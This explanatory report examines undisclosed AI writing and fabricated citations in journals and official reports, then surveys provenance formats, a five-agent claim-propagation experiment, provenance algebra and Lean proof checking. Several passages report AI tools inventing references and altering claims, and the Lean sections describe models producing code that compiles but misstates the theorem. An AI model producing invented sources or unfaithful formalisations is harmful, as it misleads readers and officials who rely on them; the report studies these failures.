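A disclosure statement could at least alert readers that a model had helped with a paper, but few authors have included one. He and Bu (2026), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, found that about 70% of 5,114 journals had an AI policy, usually one requiring disclosure. They also examined the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, and only 76 (0.1%) explicitly disclosed AI use.

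Actual AI use is far more common. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate by Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 75 of 86 researchers said they used AI tools for research.

The gap between 0.1% and 89% is partly an artefact. The two figures come from different sets of papers, and the disclosure count includes papers from 2023, when fewer people used AI and disclosure may have been less common. Many journals also don't require authors to disclose language polishing, a common use that would leave traces for a detector. Still, there is evidence of a gap that doesn't depend on a detector. Among papers in Google Scholar that still contained one of two stock ChatGPT phrases, which leave little doubt that AI was used, around 62% didn't declare its use. Authors who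 leave such phrases in are unusually careless, so this share can't be applied to all authors who use AI.

Disclosure would also be only a provenance label. A reader can't learn from "We used a chatbot to edit this paper" whether anyone looked up the references. In the 26-model study, Topaz and colleagues disclose both that they used Claude to help edit the manuscript and write analysis code, and that they reviewed and verified all of the code, analyses and text.

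## Unchecked machine output in government and consultancy reports

The analyst's note about drug A began with a label that later edits removed, but when a civil servant or consultant pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a report, there is usually no label to remove. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues searched recent UK and Swedish parliamentary texts for the names of chatbots and related terms (*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, 2026). None of the texts disclosed AI use, although the researchers' detector flagged hundreds of them.

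Readers then judge the paragraph by the document around it. When they see a ministry's crest, a gazette number or the name of a big consultancy, they assume that somebody checked the sources. "Approved by Cabinet" accurately describes who agreed to publish a policy, but it doesn't cover the reference list. A claim can therefore gain status without losing any label, because readers mistake approval of the document for validation of its contents.

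### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment on 25 March 2026 and held a further special sitting on 1 April. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published the draft in the Government Gazette on 10 April and gave the public until 10 June to respond.

The draft did carry a status label of sorts. UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) quotes the department calling the draft "a work-in-progress" and "a point of departure". These phrases warned readers that the policy might change, but no one would have read them as a warning about the sources.

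The news outlet News24 discovered that the draft cited fictitious research and published its story on 25 April, according to ITWeb. At least six of the 67 references were invented, according to Acts Online's *Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026). The minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the draft's withdrawal on 26 April. In a statement published by the government's news agency (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026), he confirmed that the draft contained fictitious sources and called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation". He also refused to treat the failure as "a mere technical issue" and promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

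The formal withdrawal took much longer. Malatsi signed the notice on 4 June, and the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) appeared in the gazette on 12 June. It took effect that day, 47 days after the announcement and two days after the comment period closed. MyBroadband found the delay hard to explain for a two-paragraph notice. Some of it may have been a wait for Cabinet's approval, which Acts Online's *Cabinet Approves Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026) reported on 5 June.

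The notice doesn't include a reason for the withdrawal, so someone who looks up the draft in the gazette can learn that the government withdrew it, but not that some of its sources didn't exist. The official explanation also softened within six weeks. By June, another minister was presenting the withdrawal as a chance to redraft the policy and set robust national standards.

### Four other cases

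In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page health staffing plan by the consultancy Deloitte. The province's *Health Human Resources Plan to Improve System Underway as Contract Awarded* (2023) listed the contract at $1.1 million, but the plan eventually cost nearly $1.6 million. In November 2025, *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.*, in the local news outlet The Independent, reported at least four references in the plan to research that doesn't seem to exist.

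Deloitte cited one of the references to support the claim that incentives cost less than recruiting and training new employees. Martha MacLeod, listed as a co-author of that reference, said that the team never did a cost-effectiveness analysis and never had the financial data for one. Another reference linked to a real journal's website, but to an article on a different subject, so anyone who clicked the link would have seen the mismatch.

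Deloitte acknowledged that the four citations were wrong and that it had used AI for a small number of citations. But it "firmly stands behind" its recommendations, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. A recommendation can be right even if its citation is wrong, but two of the false references supported claims about what saves money. Unless Deloitte can produce other evidence, those claims remain unverified.

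A month earlier, Deloitte's Australian firm had agreed to a partial refund for a government report that contained non-existent references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The corrected report later reappeared on the government's website with a provenance label, a note in its appendix that part of the work had used a generative AI system.

The US "Make America Healthy Again" report, which a White House commission released in May 2025, cited studies that didn't exist and misattributed others, according to CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*. The news site NOTUS exposed the errors about a week after publication. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and issued a corrected version. *The Washington Post* found links in the references that contained a marker OpenAI's tools add. The marker is good evidence that someone used AI to collect sources,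 but it doesn't show how much of the report a model wrote.

The fourth case reached a court. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new funding notices for its teen pregnancy prevention programme. By law, three quarters of the programme's grant money must go to repeating approaches "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The notices required grantees to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. HHS conceded in the notices that there was a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", but cited seven articles in support.

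An attorney for the organisations suing HHS couldn't find five of the articles as cited. Two seemed to be completely invented, and three had titles similar to articles in other journals. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper quoted this count and called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". His remark is an inference about AI use, not a finding, and the count comes from one side in a case that hasn't gone to trial.

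On 19 August the court's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) temporarily stopped HHS from carrying out the policy. The citations were a small part of Cooper's reasoning, which relied more on the policy's vague terms, the evidence against it and HHS's failure to explain why it changed course.

Commentary on the ruling has already overstated its certainty. The summary of Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) says a federal judge found that the policy rested on "citations that do not exist", but Cooper wrote that the studies "appear" not to exist or not to support the claims. Crosscheck also credits a quotation to the wrong appeals court, which is a false provenance label.

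In October 2025, KPMG published a report under its own name on how organisations were using AI agents. The AI-detection company GPTZero examined the report's 45 citations. Only five pointed accurately to real sources, according to Going Concern, while 28 altered a real source's title or other details and 12 were too vague to trace. About half of the cited claims seemed false or misattributed. UBS, the UK's National Health Service and others disputed what KPMG had written about them, and the firm withdrew the report in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

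GPTZero noted that consultancies use condensed endnotes, which make it hard to match a citation to a source. Vague references are therefore harder to disprove, since nobody can prove that a work doesn't exist without knowing which work the writer meant. KPMG's report was unusually easy to refute because it described named organisations, which knew what they had and hadn't done.

| Document | Who wrote and approved it | Who found the fault | Time public before exposure | What changed | AI use |
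|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African AI policy | Communications department, with Cabinet approval | News24 | 15 days | Minister withdrew it | "Most plausible explanation", according to the minister |
| Newfoundland and Labrador staffing plan | Deloitte, for the health department | The Independent | About 6 months | Deloitte conceded four citations but kept its advice | Admitted for a few citations |
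| "Make America Healthy Again" report | White House commission | NOTUS | About a week | White House revised the references | Inferred |
| US teen pregnancy notices | HHS | Opponents' attorney | About 3 weeks | Court blocked the policy for now | Inferred, with no court finding |
| KPMG report on AI agents | KPMG | GPTZero | About 8 months | KPMG pulled it | Inferred |

### Whether corrections reach later documents

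Nobody seems to have systematically traced how these five documents were later used. The limited evidence suggests that official documents can have consequences well before anyone checks their sources.

HHS cancelled nearly all of the programme's existing grants three days after issuing its notices, and applications for new ones closed on 23 July, almost a month before the ruling. King County, one of the plaintiffs, had by then proposed a new abstinence-only programme to fit the notices. The court's order stopped HHS from awarding money under the new rules but didn't restore the cancelled grants.

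Newfoundland and Labrador was already acting on Deloitte's plan when it announced a review of nursing levels, and it chose Deloitte for that work too. The provincial government's *Provincial Government Selects Preferred Proponent for Core Staffing Review* describes the review as complementing "ongoing actions" under the plan. A correction would therefore have had to reach people who were already working from the plan, though this doesn't show that officials relied on any of the four false references. The plan was still on the government's website, without a disclosure of AI use, when The Independent published its story.

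The clearest sign of copying comes from Australia. AInauten's *‘Scary’* summarises a *Guardian* analysis that found dozens of submissions to parliamentary inquiries with invented sources or wrong summaries of real research. In some cases, committee reports had already cited submissions whose sources mostly appeared to be hallucinations. The cited submissions are real, so a member of parliament reading such a report would have to open them to discover the invented sources. AInauten's account is second-hand and includes no rate, so it establishes only that committee reports sometimes cite such submissions.

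A correction can spread quickly when people are still writing about a document. The journal editorial *Call for comments on and withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy* cites sources consulted on 10 April, the day the draft was published, and News24's exposé of 25 April, so its author evidently had time to add the withdrawal. Readers of KPMG's report had eight months to reuse its claims before the firm withdrew it. The Decoder reports that GPTZero's chief executive warned of "secondary hallucinations" as people and AI systems recycle such reports. This is plausible, but no one has measured it yet.

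### How much official text is machine-written

Researchers have begun to measure AI writing in official documents but have not measured fabricated references in them. Suvanto and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on parliamentary texts from 2014 to 2020 and on versions that language models wrote from summaries. They then applied it to 4,209 UK written statements and 13,565 Swedish motions from 2021 onwards.

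When they classified each text as a whole, the flagged share rose from 0.13% in 2021 to 2.1% in early 2026 for the UK, and from 0.03% in the 2021–22 session to 6.5% in the 2025–26 session for Sweden. When they counted a text if any single paragraph looked machine-written, the latest figures were 15.5% for the UK and 9.4% for Sweden. This second method makes more mistakes. It flagged 2.4% of UK statements from 2021, when practically nobody in parliament used a language model, and 3.5% from 2022, nearly all of which came before ChatGPT. Subtracting those false positives leaves roughly 12 to 13% of recent UK statements with at least one machine-written paragraph.

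Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, on 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese official sources. The average share of a document's text that Pangram flagged rose from near zero in 2021 to 5% for the US sources and 7% for the Chinese ones by early 2026, with wide margins of error (1 to 11% and 2 to 12%). China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on generative AI, had the highest share, at 13%. Only four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal.

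The two US sources closest to AI policy showed no signal of AI text, but the result for the White House science office is based on only five documents from 2026. If a tenth of the office's documents contained AI text, a sample of five would include none of them 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The maker of Pangram, the detector used, helped fund the study, and there is little independent evidence of how well Pangram works in Chinese.

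Both studies measure provenance, so neither can show how much of this text anyone checked.

### Only exposed failures get counted

No one seems to have audited references across government reports, as has been done for scientific journals. There seem to be counts only for single documents that had already attracted suspicion, such as South Africa's draft, so averaging them would not give the error rate of a typical report. CISAC cites one such count, of 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which later corrected some of its links.

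The known cases probably overrepresent prominent documents with determined critics. An AI policy with AI-generated references was an obvious story for journalists, and HHS's opponents wanted to win a lawsuit. A routine report on road maintenance may never get the same attention. Five known cases would be consistent with 50 faulty documents that each had a 10% chance of exposure, or with 5,000 that each had a 0.1% chance.

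Selection also distorts the comparisons in the table. Outsiders found the fault in all five cases, but an invented reference that a department caught before publication would not have become a case. The times to exposure, from a week to eight months, exclude documents with faults no one has found yet, so the typical faulty report probably goes undetected for longer.

A random sample would avoid these problems. If auditors drew 300 government reports at random, checked every reference and found none invented, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of reports were affected. Checking would be slow, because policy reports cite many ministry papers and web pages that academic databases don't cover.

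## Passing a claim on with its status as structured data

South Africa's Cabinet approved its draft AI policy as a whole, so readers couldn't learn from that approval whether anyone had checked a particular reference. Several research groups have proposed giving each claim its own record instead, with the claim's status in separate fields from its wording. The analyst's note about drug A might become:

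| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | Drug A may reduce B |
| Source | A chatbot, in answer to an analyst's question |
| Evidence | None attached |
| Check status | Not checked |
| History | Analyst's notes, then briefing, then summary |

A consultant who needed a slide bullet would edit only the claim's content. Software would copy the source, evidence and check status, and add a line to the history. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" would still distort the claim's certainty, but the bullet would be labeled "not checked".

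The record helps only if nobody treats one field as a substitute for another. Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026) make this an explicit rule in *Knowledization*. In their design, a known source doesn't count as support for a claim, and support alone isn't enough to certify it. The check field has three values (certified, rejected and unresolved), so a claim that nobody could test isn't recorded as rejected.

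*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes labels that apply to whole web pages and mix provenance with validation. Their supervision level runs from 0, for machine-written text that nobody reviewed, to 3, for text that people wrote without AI, and AI agents are meant to give level 3 the most weight. A columnist's hunch about drug A would therefore outrank a machine-written article that an editor had checked and corrected. Publishers would sign their labels. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that a publisher can sign a false one, but the signature makes it possible to trace the false label and revoke the publisher's key.

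### PROV and nanopublications

Formats for such records have existed for years. The web standards body W3C published a general one, PROV, in 2013. In W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), an entity is a thing such as a document, an activity uses or produces entities, and an agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for them. In simplified PROV notation, part of the slide's history would be:

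```
wasDerivedFrom(slide, briefing)
wasAttributedTo(slide, consultant)
wasDerivedFrom(briefing, note)
wasAttributedTo(note, chatbot)
```

PROV can also mark a derivation as a revision or a quotation, and it can describe where the record itself came from. It has less support for validation. A fact-checker could describe a check as an activity that used the claim and produced a report, but would need to add terms for the verdict. PROV's "invalidation" relation is for things that cease to exist or expire, such as a painting lost in a plane crash, and not for claims that turn out to be false.

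W3C also leaves open when one thing counts as derived from another. In its example, an artist mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint, even though the artist prepared it for the same work. A model with ten documents in its prompt poses the same problem, because a record of what the model received doesn't show which documents shaped the answer.

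HL7, the organisation behind the health-data standard FHIR, adapted PROV for medical records. In HL7's *Resource Provenance*, the provenance record points to the medical record, so someone can export the medical record without its history.

Nanopublications apply the idea to single claims. *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (2022) describes their three parts: an assertion, its provenance, and information about the publication itself, such as who created it and when. *Nanopublications* (Kuhn, Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a database of bird diets. The assertion is that a hairy woodpecker ate a bark beetle in conifer woodland in 1962. The provenance part points to a study in a 1985 paper, and the publication part identifies the software that made the entry and the database it used.

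A nanopublication's identifier contains a hash of the whole entry, so software can detect any later change. Nobody can therefore add the result of a check to an existing entry. A reviewer has to publish a new nanopublication that refers to the old one, and readers have to find it.

By 2018 there were 10.8 million nanopublications, but they listed only 41 different creators, because a few groups had converted large biomedical databases. New publishing happens on a much smaller scale. Nanopub Registry's *How many nanopublications have been published?* (2026) reports roughly 80,000 signed entries in the current registry and describes the older ones, about 11 million and mostly unsigned, as an archive. That answer is itself a signed nanopublication, so anyone can verify who signed it, but its provenance part only links to another nanopublication and contains no record of anyone checking the figure.

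AI agents may soon add many more nanopublications. Knowledge Pixels, a company that makes nanopublication software, now lets coding agents publish in their own name. Newer formats are designed for agents. *Traxia* (2026) adds a required account of the reasoning from evidence to conclusion, which nanopublications lack, and *Symposium* (2026) provides a specification and software for communities of AI scientist agents that keep auditable records.

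### Five agents, with and without a record

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether a record helps when language models pass claims to one another. They used claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER labeled "not enough info", meaning the available evidence from Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted them. Each claim went through five agents in a row, each a fresh call to a model with no memory of earlier calls.

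In the text-only version, each agent read the previous agent's text and wrote a summary for the next one. In the version with records, each agent received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and had to return everything in JSON, a common format for structured data. No agent received new evidence in either version.

The five models were Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B. Each model ran a chain by itself, and a mixed chain used all five in that order. Cao and Dou ran every claim through each chain three times.

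Another model then compared each output with the original claim. If the output and the original implied each other, the claim counted as unchanged. If the output implied the original but not the reverse, the agent had added something. A separate score measured contradictions. The table gives percentages, with the one-model rows averaged over the five models.

| Measure and chain | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
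|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim unchanged: one model, text only | 74.7 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 64.0 | 62.7 |
| Claim unchanged: one model, with records | 98.1 | 97.3 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Claim unchanged: mixed, text only | 93.5 | 90.3 | 79.3 | 41.6 | 31.3 |
| Claim unchanged: mixed, with records | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.8 | 95.7 |
| Record intact: one model | 90.5 | 84.3 | 91.9 | 93.6 | 91.5 |
| Record intact: mixed | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 64.6 | 99.9 |

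By the end of the text-only mixed chain, 28.9% of outputs had added something to the claim and 20.7% contradicted it. With records, these shares were 0.7% and 2.1%.

The text-only rows also provide evidence on whether switching models does additional damage, which the paraphrasing experiments by Belem and colleagues left open. The one-model chains changed a quarter of the claims at the first step and only another 12% of the original total over the next four steps. The mixed chain started better because it began with Qwen, which changed the fewest or nearly the fewest claims of the five models at the first step. If Qwen also preserved 93.5% of claims in its own chain, the other four models averaged about 70% on their first step. If each of the five had changed its input as often as it changes an original claim, at most about 22% of claims would have survived the mixed chain. In fact 31% did,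 so handing a text to a new model seems nearly as risky as rewriting it for the first time.

Much of that loss came from the fourth agent, Mistral. Cao and Dou never varied the agents' order, so they can't tell how much of it was due to the model and how much to its late position in the chain.

### Did the records work, or did the models just copy?

Prompting every agent for a "concise verified summary" probably made the text-only results look worse, because the agents had nothing to verify the claim with. A small model might instead correct the claim from memory or add background. Both count as changes, though Cao and Dou note that an output can contradict an unsupported claim without being false.

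The records may also have worked mainly by stopping the models from rewriting the claim. Cao and Dou compared numerical representations of each output and the original claim to measure how far apart their meanings were. The average distance was 0.000 for the first three agents in the mixed chain with records. Even a light paraphrase would normally produce a larger distance, so nearly all of these outputs must have been exact or near-exact copies. A form with a field for the claim makes copying easy, and FEVER claims are single sentences, so there is little to summarise.

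Copying works very well for passing on a claim that doesn't need rewording. But most of the trouble comes from handoffs that shorten, translate or combine text, and the experiment can't show how well a record would survive those. A useful control would give the agents the same form without any status fields. If the claims survived just as well, the form rather than the status fields would explain their survival. Cao and Dou leave the separate effects of the record's components to future work.

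An output counted as intact if it was valid JSON and its support status, source, evidence and history matched what that agent had received. Mistral returned only 64.6% of records intact. Granite's 99.9% at the next step therefore doesn't mean that it repaired the rest, since it was scored against the records it received.

The figures limit how many records could have come through all five agents intact. In the mixed chain, the share must be between 64.2%, if no record failed twice, and 64.6%, the rate at the worst step. In the one-model chains, where 84 to 94% of records came through each step intact, the same reasoning gives a range of 52 to 84% for the whole chain, or about 60% if failures at different steps were independent. A failed record may still have kept its "unsupported" status, since a wrong number of handoffs in the history was enough to fail it.

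A system could avoid these failures by having ordinary software store the record, send the model only the text it needs to rewrite, and reattach the status and other fields afterwards. Some academic search tools handle references similarly. Small or error-prone models then couldn't corrupt the status fields, but they could still turn the content into a different claim from the one someone had checked.

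### How labels combine when claims merge

Reports usually combine claims, and the result needs a label of its own. Suppose a writer concludes that taking drug A every eight hours is safe, based on three claims:

- *p*, proved: if the drug's half-life is six hours, this schedule keeps its concentration in the blood below a certain limit. A proof checker has confirmed the calculation.
- *r*, reported once: the half-life is six hours, according to a single trial.
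- *u*, unchecked: concentrations below the limit are harmless, according to a chatbot.

Under a weakest-link rule, the conclusion gets the lowest of the three labels, "unchecked". That is fair, because the conclusion fails if the chatbot was wrong. But a pharmacologist who sees only this label can't tell that just one of the three claims needs attention first.

Database researchers often need to trace a query's result back to the entries that produced it, so they have developed a rule that keeps every source. Grädel and Tannen (2017) describe its algebra in *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*. Each source gets a symbol. Multiplication represents joint use, where the result needs all the sources, and addition represents alternative use, where any one of them is enough. *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) states both as formal properties. The conclusion about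 drug A needs all three of its sources, so its record is *p* · *r* · *u*.

Now suppose that the writer finds a reviewed guideline, *g*, which also states that concentrations below the limit are harmless. The record becomes

*p* · *r* · (*u* + *g*) = *p* · *r* · *u* + *p* · *r* · *g*

This describes two routes to the same conclusion. They can be combined into a single label by giving each route the lowest label on it, then giving the conclusion the higher of those two labels. If "reviewed" ranks between "reported once" and "proved", the chatbot route is "unchecked" and the guideline route is "reported once", so the conclusion is "reported once". Grädel and Tannen include the equivalent rule for security clearances. A result that needs both a public and a secret document is secret, but it is public if the public document is enough by itself.

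A cruder weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest label of any cited source, would still give "unchecked". Citing the chatbot alongside the guideline would then lower the claim's label, which would encourage writers to leave weak sources out.

Keeping the full expression also makes later updates easy. If someone refutes the chatbot's claim, *u* becomes 0 and only the guideline route remains. Grädel and Tannen prove that substituting labels at the start gives the same result as computing the general expression first and substituting them later. The same expression works with confidence scores, which are multiplied along each route. With scores of 1 for *p*, 0.8 for *r*, 0.3 for *u* and 0.9 for *g*, the chatbot route scores 0.24 and the guideline route 0.72. Reading these as probabilities assumes that errors in the sources are independent, which is often doubtful.

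A record of sources can also reveal the kind of amplification that Greenberg found in citation networks. Five reviews of one experiment, *e*, would appear as *e* + *e* + *e* + *e* + *e*, which shows that they share a single source, while a label such as "reported five times" would hide this.

### What each rule costs

Weakest-link labels quickly stop being informative because nearly every conclusion ends up with the same label. If 20% of source claims are unchecked, a conclusion that depends on five independent claims has a 67% chance of being labeled "unchecked" (1 − 0.8⁵). For a conclusion that combines five of these from separate sources, the chance is 99.6% (1 − 0.8²⁵).

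A record that keeps every source grows as claims are combined. If each new claim combines five others, a single sentence can have 125 sources after three rounds. The record grows further when different sources could support the same part of a claim. For a conclusion with ten necessary parts, each with two possible sources, a record written out in full lists 1,024 combinations of sources.

*Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) describes ways to shrink such expressions. One is to ignore how many times a source or route occurs. Another is to delete a route that needs everything another route needs and more, so that *p* · *r* + *p* · *r* · *u* becomes *p* · *r*. Both save space by discarding detail that somebody might later want.

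Even without merging, the overhead can be large. In the 2018 nanopublication collection, the claims themselves made up only 16% of the stored statements. In *Reliable Granular References to Changing Linked Data*, Kuhn, Willighagen and colleagues (2017) think the resulting large increase in size probably slowed adoption.

*Data Flow Control* (2026) argues for tracking only what a given policy requires. A publisher's policy of printing no conclusion that depends on an unchecked claim, for example, wouldn't require the full expression. Another compromise would be to keep the weakest-link label and add a pointer to its cause, such as "unchecked because of *u*". This is short and shows the pharmacologist where to start.

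Some conclusions don't fit the algebra well. For example, "No trial has found that drug A causes harm" depends on the absence of such a trial. *Data Flow Control* notes that there is no universally accepted way to record provenance for operations that subtract one set of data from another.

The algebra also requires knowing which sources a conclusion used and whether it needed all of them. A database query specifies this exactly, but a language model that merges three documents doesn't, and its account of what it used may be wrong. Even linking a claim to its evidence can be difficult. In one of Jiao and colleagues' studies, exact grounding (tying a claim to the right objects and evidence records) succeeded only 17.3% of the time. That work concerned sensor data, so the rate may be quite different for text.

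### When two sentences make the same claim

If a pharmacologist has checked the claim "drug A may reduce B", software must determine whether the "checked" label also applies to "drug A lowers B". Comparing hashes of the exact text is reliable but too strict, since changing even a comma produces a different hash.

In *Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications*, Kuhn, Barbano and colleagues (2013) proposed reducing the variety by writing claims in a standard form called AIDA. An AIDA sentence is atomic (it contains one thought), independent (it makes sense alone), declarative (it could be true or false) and absolute (it leaves out how certain the claim is and how it was discovered). "A trial suggests that drug A may reduce B" becomes "Drug A reduces B", and the uncertainty moves to the provenance part of the record. Kuhn (2018) points out in *Using the AIDA Language to Formally Organize Scientific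 Claims* that reports that differ only in certainty or method can then share one identifier.

Removing the hedge from a claim's text makes claims easier to match, but it also produces the sentence on the consultant's slide. Anyone who copies that sentence without its record loses the hedge, so the design itself causes a certainty distortion. Software should therefore restore the hedge whenever it shows such a claim to a reader.

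People also find it hard to leave out hedges and methods. When 16 biomedical researchers rewrote conclusions from paper abstracts as 163 AIDA sentences, 70% of the sentences were perfect. Most rule violations were mentions of certainty or method, which AIDA forbids and which appeared in 15% of all the sentences.

Two standard sentences can make the same claim in different words. Kuhn and colleagues define two sentences as having the same meaning if most English speakers would give them equivalent interpretations. Surveying most English speakers isn't possible, so the team tried grouping sentences by the words they share. They mixed the researchers' sentences with about 119,000 others on gene functions. On average, 99.2% of the sentences grouped with one of the researchers' came from the same original text. But the test was fairly easy because there were only five original texts, and sentences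 from the same text don't necessarily have the same meaning. Shared words are also a poor way to distinguish "drug A reduces B" from "drug A does not reduce B". The team expected users to remove wrong matches by hand.

Cao and Dou's comparison is better suited to this because it requires each sentence to imply the other. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" should fail, since the original doesn't imply the firmer version. But a pair passes if the model assigns a probability of at least 30% to implication in each direction. That threshold worked best on 145 examples, but it means two sentences can count as the same claim even when the model rates implication as less likely than not. A higher threshold would be safer for passing on a "checked" label.

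Many claims overlap without being the same, and Kuhn suggests linking them as more general or more specific. In a review of whether open-access papers receive more citations, for instance, most of the publications had tested a narrower claim, such as one about astronomy and physics. A check on the narrow claim doesn't count as a check on the general one. In this case, a check on the general claim doesn't count as a check on the narrow one either, because open-access papers could receive more citations on average while astronomy was an exception.

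Small differences can also add up, as they did in the radiology sentence about pleural effusions. A lenient comparison might have passed each step. A record should therefore keep the wording that someone checked, and software should compare every new version with that wording instead of the previous version.

The two kinds of matching error have different consequences. If software wrongly attaches "checked" to a claim, it upgrades the claim's status. If it wrongly attaches "retracted", somebody probably wastes time looking into a sound claim. It therefore makes sense to pass on warnings after a loose match, but to require a close match or a person's decision before passing on approval. When the match isn't close enough, the software can label the claim "derived from a checked claim, not itself checked".

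## Checking again, correcting later, and who has a reason to do it

When software can't tell whether an old "checked" label still fits a reworded claim, the alternative is to check the new wording. How practical this is depends on the claim. A computer can recheck a formal proof without trusting whoever wrote it, but nobody can rerun a drug trial every time a consultant summarizes its result on a slide.

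### What a proof checker settles

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three came with code in Lean, the proof-checking language, whereas Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the 722 did.

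*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean's checking program, called the kernel, rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow, so it would have caught a sign error like OpenAI's.

Formal proofs used to take too much work for this to matter much. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

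But the kernel checks only the formal statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can't establish whether that statement is the intended one. The Xena Project gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, which would alert the writer to the mistake.

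A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can still be proved. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses as an example the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. One faulty version states only that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large as it is at y, which is trivially true because x can be y.

Xena Project found that, of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed the code covered more. But *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, puts a "Lean" badge on any group of papers with a formalisation, and a reader could easily take the badge to mean that Lean has checked the main result.

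### Comparing the formal statement with the text

Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement, and how much work that takes varies a lot. One of OpenAI's papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement of this result is nine lines long and uses a standard library definition, which leaves little room for error. By contrast, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena Project knows of nobody who has carefully checked all of them.

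That formalisation also shows why checking again can be better than trusting an old label. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found an issue in a published argument and had to take another route. The argument would have kept the label "published in a journal" indefinitely, despite the issue.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often translations into Lean go wrong. They had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks and accepted a translation only if it compiled and two language models graded its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed the full test. Human reviewers confirmed that real mistranslations accounted for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points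 between these figures.

One of those statements was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets the translated conditions, and the translated statement is false.

Letting the agent see the compiler's error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but 22 of those points came from translations that failed the faithfulness test. Compiler feedback pushes a model towards valid code, which may not be a faithful translation.

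Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements without tools. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, rejected 54 of their translations, but two stronger models reviewed those 54 and found real errors in only four. The true number of errors is probably somewhat higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted and Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers.

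Checking a written argument as well as its conclusion raises a different problem. *LeanSide* (2026) describes software that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, that would have kept the code from compiling. The software corrected the slip to make the code compile, so Lean checked a step that the student hadn't written.

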